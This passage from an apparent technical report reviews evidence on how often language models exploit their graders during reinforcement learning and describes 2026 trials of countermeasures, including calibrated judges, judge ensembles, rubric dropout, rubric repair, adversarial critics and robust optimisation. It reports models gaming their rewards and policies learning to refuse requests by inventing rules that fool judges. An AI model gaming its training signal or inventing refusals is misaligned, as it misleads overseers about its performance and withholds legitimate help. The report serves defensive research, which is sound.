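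Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Even rare attempts can matter in a long training run. If one in every 10,000 outputs during R1-Zero's training had been an attempt to game the grader, there would have been more than 500 attempts, and each successful one would have earned a reward.

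### The missing rates and comparisons

Developers have published very little about how often their policies exploit rewards in production training. Google's figures of 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the shortcuts, so they don't show what proportion of all outputs used a shortcut. DeepSeek's graph shows a trend but doesn't count exploits. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

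Anthropic trained a model in its real production coding environments and tracked when it began to exploit them. The model had already learned about reward hacks from documents written to teach it about them, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary model would find them. The experiment mainly tested whether reward hacking spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, it spread strongly in Anthropic's model, but a later reproduction with open models got consistent reward hacking and much less consistent misbehaviour elsewhere.

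More figures are available for finished models, and these may be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A low rate after training doesn't show which rewards the developers used or how much exploitation they had to correct during training. Beigi and colleagues found that a model with a low rate may still be able to exploit a grader.

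No developer seems to have published a controlled comparison of judged and verifiable rewards on a flagship model. The closest experiments used much smaller models. Shum and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on a policy with 30 billion parameters, while R1 has about 660 billion.

Cost is only part of the reason. DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1-Zero's training at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating that run with a learned reward on the same problems would have cost about the same, plus the cost of training and running the reward model. The larger models of 2026 probably cost more to train, but a developer could make the comparison on a single specialist before merging it with the others.

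## Trials of safeguards against exploitation

Developers who must train on a score can try to make exploitation harder by changing how the grader produces the score, which criteria it applies, or how the training algorithm uses the score. Researchers tested several such safeguards in 2026, mostly on policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A trial is convincing only if exploitation occurs in a run without the safeguard, and several of these trials had no such run.

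### Changing the score

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge's confidence as the reward. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a maths problem and an answer and returns probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. Judges often favour one position in a list of options, so the researchers ask twice, with the options in both orders, and average the results. They then calibrate the averaged probability p:

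$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The parameters a and b were fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, which gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, and both stayed fixed during training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71. Training used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths for 100 steps and changed only the reward.

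| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same base model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The policy trained with FuturixAI's judge, which had no access to reference answers, scored about the same as the policy trained on the answer key (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points). The random-reward run rules out the explanation that any reward would have helped.

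The judge also stayed calibrated as the policy changed. Over 25,600 training outputs, its expected calibration error was 0.074, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Calibration was worse in a second experiment, which used 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight. The judge's probabilities of correctness averaged 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. After 50 steps, the policy had gained 1.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 3.1 when the answer key supplied the rewards.

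The experiment does not show that calibration caused the gains, because the ordinary judge went through the same averaging and calibration, and no run used FuturixAI's judge without them. The policies trained with the two judges differed by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise. Neither judge showed signs of exploitation in 100 steps, so the trial provides little evidence about which would resist it longer. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and scoring took 146 of the 340 seconds in each step.

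Using several judges could help if they make different mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used pairs of judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science rubrics. Averaging two judges' ratings did no better than using the better judge alone, so the researchers added two rules.

The first rule gives more weight to a confident judge. Each judge assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 5, which give an average rating and a variance, and the judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 3, while another puts 50% each on 1 and 5. Their average ratings are 3.9 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.20, so the combined rating is 3.74 instead of the unweighted 3.45. Under the second rule, if the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points for medicine), the output gets the average reward of the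 rest of its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from that output.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted, with disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded this evaluation, but a judge from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, ranked the same policy first. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference of less than one of the 99 test questions.

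The result depended heavily on the threshold. With a different pair of judges, dropping 5% of outputs raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% to 0.301. It is hard to see why dropping only 2% would lower the score so much. Large chance differences between training runs would explain the pattern but also cast doubt on the main gain. The researchers chose the medical threshold on prompts from the same benchmark that produced the main result, which makes that gain look better than it would on new prompts.

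Disagreement between judges can reveal only errors that they do not share. The policies that learned to refuse a request and invent a rule against it fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of those two might have kept rewarding them. Also, when only one judge correctly marks down an output, the rule sets the output's advantage to zero when it should be negative.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried a much simpler safeguard, a length penalty. After training with GPT-4o-mini alone, 43% of the policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. The penalty cut this to 0.2%, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Like retraining a judge on empty answers or adding a missing unit test, a length penalty fixes only a flaw that the developer already knows about.

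### Changing the criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* tests whether hiding some criteria at random reduces the reward for shortcuts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on prompts and rubrics from outside the training set. Without dropout, the reference score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same outputs climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, the reference score without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

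With dropout, the reward omits about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, chosen again at every step, but always keeps at least three. All outputs in a group are scored on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

If each criterion disappears with probability f, the average effect is to multiply every criterion's contribution by 1 − f, which GRPO's normalisation removes. Dropout therefore works through the noise it adds. Before normalisation, the variance of an output's advantage is

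$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the output beats its group's average on that criterion. Suppose two outputs each have an advantage of 1 under the full rubric. One owes it to a single criterion, and the other gains 0.1 on each of ten. With f at 50%, both average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The policy gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, and their experiments do not establish it as the cause.

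The table shows the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, with no dropout, 30% and 50%.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer with a reference judge would have gotten better results by stopping an ordinary run near its peak (67.5% on ResearchQA) than by continuing to train with dropout.

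The medical gains may be due to chance. When the researchers ran the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout a second time, it averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. The 8B gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are more than twice the difference between the two 50% dropout runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In reported comparisons, block dropout raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. Dropping too many criteria also hurts performance. At 60% dropout, the 8B medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout.

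*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find criteria missing from the rubric before training starts, which dropout cannot do. A model tries to write an answer that satisfies every criterion but fails the task. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia passes a rubric that checks only the capital. If the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without a change.

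On pairs of answers where the better one was known, the repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at picking it, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria in one test, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

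Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On HealthBench-Hard, which was outside the training domain, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with the originals. This is good evidence that repair makes rubrics more useful for training, but weak evidence that it prevents exploitation. Each run had only about 47 updates, from three passes through the data at 128 prompts per batch, while the reference score in the unprotected medical run began to fall after about 240. The researchers did not compare the training score with a reference judge's score over time. GPT-4.1-mini graded the outputs in training and GPT-4.1 graded the final policies, so the two graders may miss the same flaws.

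Repairs made in advance also cannot cover everything a policy will learn. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy. For each output, the critic proposes a check that it expects the output to fail, such as whether a doubtful fact in a biography is true or whether a program handles a difficult input. An external validator runs the check, and the critic earns the reward if the output fails, while the policy earns it if the output passes. A perfect critic would find a failing check whenever one existed, so an output that passed its check would not need any others.

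Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, using a validator that compares facts with Wikipedia. Their critic-based method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for checking every fact and 72.3% for a reward model. It used about 77,000 validator calls, while checking every fact used 439,000. The validator also measured the final results, so these percentages would not reveal any errors it makes.

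Tests with the 4B model separated the roles of the critic and the validator.

| Set-up | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With a fixed critic, the policy raised its accuracy partly by stating fewer facts, whereas with a trained critic it stated more correct facts and far fewer wrong ones. In code, a fixed critic showed a similar weakness. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The resulting gap on HumanEval was only 1.2 points, or two problems.

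The random-verdict run shows that a critic can reduce the number of checks needed but cannot replace them. The method therefore suits claims that a tool can check by looking them up or running them, and it would be much harder to apply to tone or medical judgement.

### Changing the optimisation

The KL penalty has done little to prevent exploitation. It helped no more than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it did not stop policies from exploiting non-reasoning judges.

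Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a different penalty from how far the proxy can be trusted. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the starting policy's behaviour. Many possible true rewards fit that description, and the method trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, the gain in true reward is at least

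$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. Suppose m is 1 and χ² is 2. If ρ is 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.46. If ρ is 0.4, the bound is −0.52, so the true reward may have fallen. Subtracting m² spares the policy a penalty for the movement needed to raise the proxy. If χ² were 1 in the second case, the guaranteed gain would be 0.4.

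The researchers tested the method on four simulated control problems, such as traffic and blood glucose, and on one language model. The language model's proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The method achieved a higher worst-case reward than ORPO, an earlier distance penalty, and was competitive with it on the true reward. The method maximises worst-case reward, so its lead on that measure partly follows from its design. An ensemble of reward models, tested on the language model alone, raised the true reward only slightly.

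The developer must also supply ρ, which the researchers chose by trying several values. They say no principled method exists for selecting the best one. Estimating χ² requires training another network, and when ORPO's network had too little training, ORPO's policies visited situations that the starting policy never had. CALIF, the correction for constraint checkers, also compares outputs with the starting model, but it uses their likelihood as part of the reward.

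If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, correcting them looks easy. Replacing each reward r with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

makes the average reward 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted output gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Under GRPO, however, this changes nothing when J is positive, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages as they were. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the correction makes the update 1/J times as large, noise included, much as a higher learning rate would.

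A correction of this kind can change what the policy learns only if it treats some outputs or questions differently from others, which requires knowing where the errors are. That may be why a correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment with wrong answer keys, even though they gave it the true error rate. The overall rate does not show which questions are mislabelled and so need the update reversed.

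Exploitation also causes a problem by changing the error rates. In the earlier example of a phrase that the grader always accepts, a correction fitted at the start would keep dividing by 0.7 even after J had turned negative.

### How much trusted checking a score needs

A small number of trusted labels can correct a score's overall level. When FuturixAI's judge gave a program a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the program was correct only 74% of the time. Recalibrating on 100 labelled programs lowered the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But this recalibration never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot fix cases where the judge scores a wrong program above a correct one.

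Trusted checks help more when they form part of the reward. Rentschler and Roberts kept training stable with known answers to just a tenth of the problems, and the best policy in the SWE-RM experiments was trained with a reward that included test results. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried a similar mixture on their hard problems. They gave 1 to answers that matched the answer key and up to 0.5 to wrong answers, depending on how far the solution got before its first error.

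To measure that progress, the judge assigns each step a probability of containing the first error. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, and the judge assigns 60% to step 7 and 40% to step 3. Six steps are sound if the first error is at step 7, and two if it is at step 3, so the expected progress is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The reward is half of that, 0.22. This gave the policy a signal from the 42% to 51% of groups in which every answer was wrong.

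| Reward on hard problems | MATH-500 accuracy | Approximate minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 74.1% | 13.5 |
| Answer key alone | 75.3% | 4 |
| Answer key and partial credit | 75.7% | 8 |

None of these differences is statistically clear. Partial credit doubled the time per step for a gain of 0.4 points over the answer key, so there is little reason to add it when an answer key exists.

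Choosing what to check can make a limited number of trusted checks more useful. Wu and colleagues checked four proposed facts per biography, out of about 30 in a typical one. For the 8B policy, this came to 4,800 checks in each of 16 rounds. They did not test whether fewer checks would have been enough.

No trial here varied how often trusted checks ran, but Beigi and colleagues' experiment with planted loopholes gives some indication of the effect. A correct reward nearly ended the exploitation, but much of it came back within 22 steps once the faulty reward returned. Alternating long stretches with and without trusted rewards would therefore probably fail once a policy has learned an exploit. Spreading a few trusted checks through every batch looks safer.

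Developers can also keep trusted checks out of the reward and use them to decide when to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but it graded the policy only every 20 steps, which was often enough to detect the peak near step 240. This method works only if the reference judge's scores fall when the policy gets worse, so it would not have caught the invented refusals.
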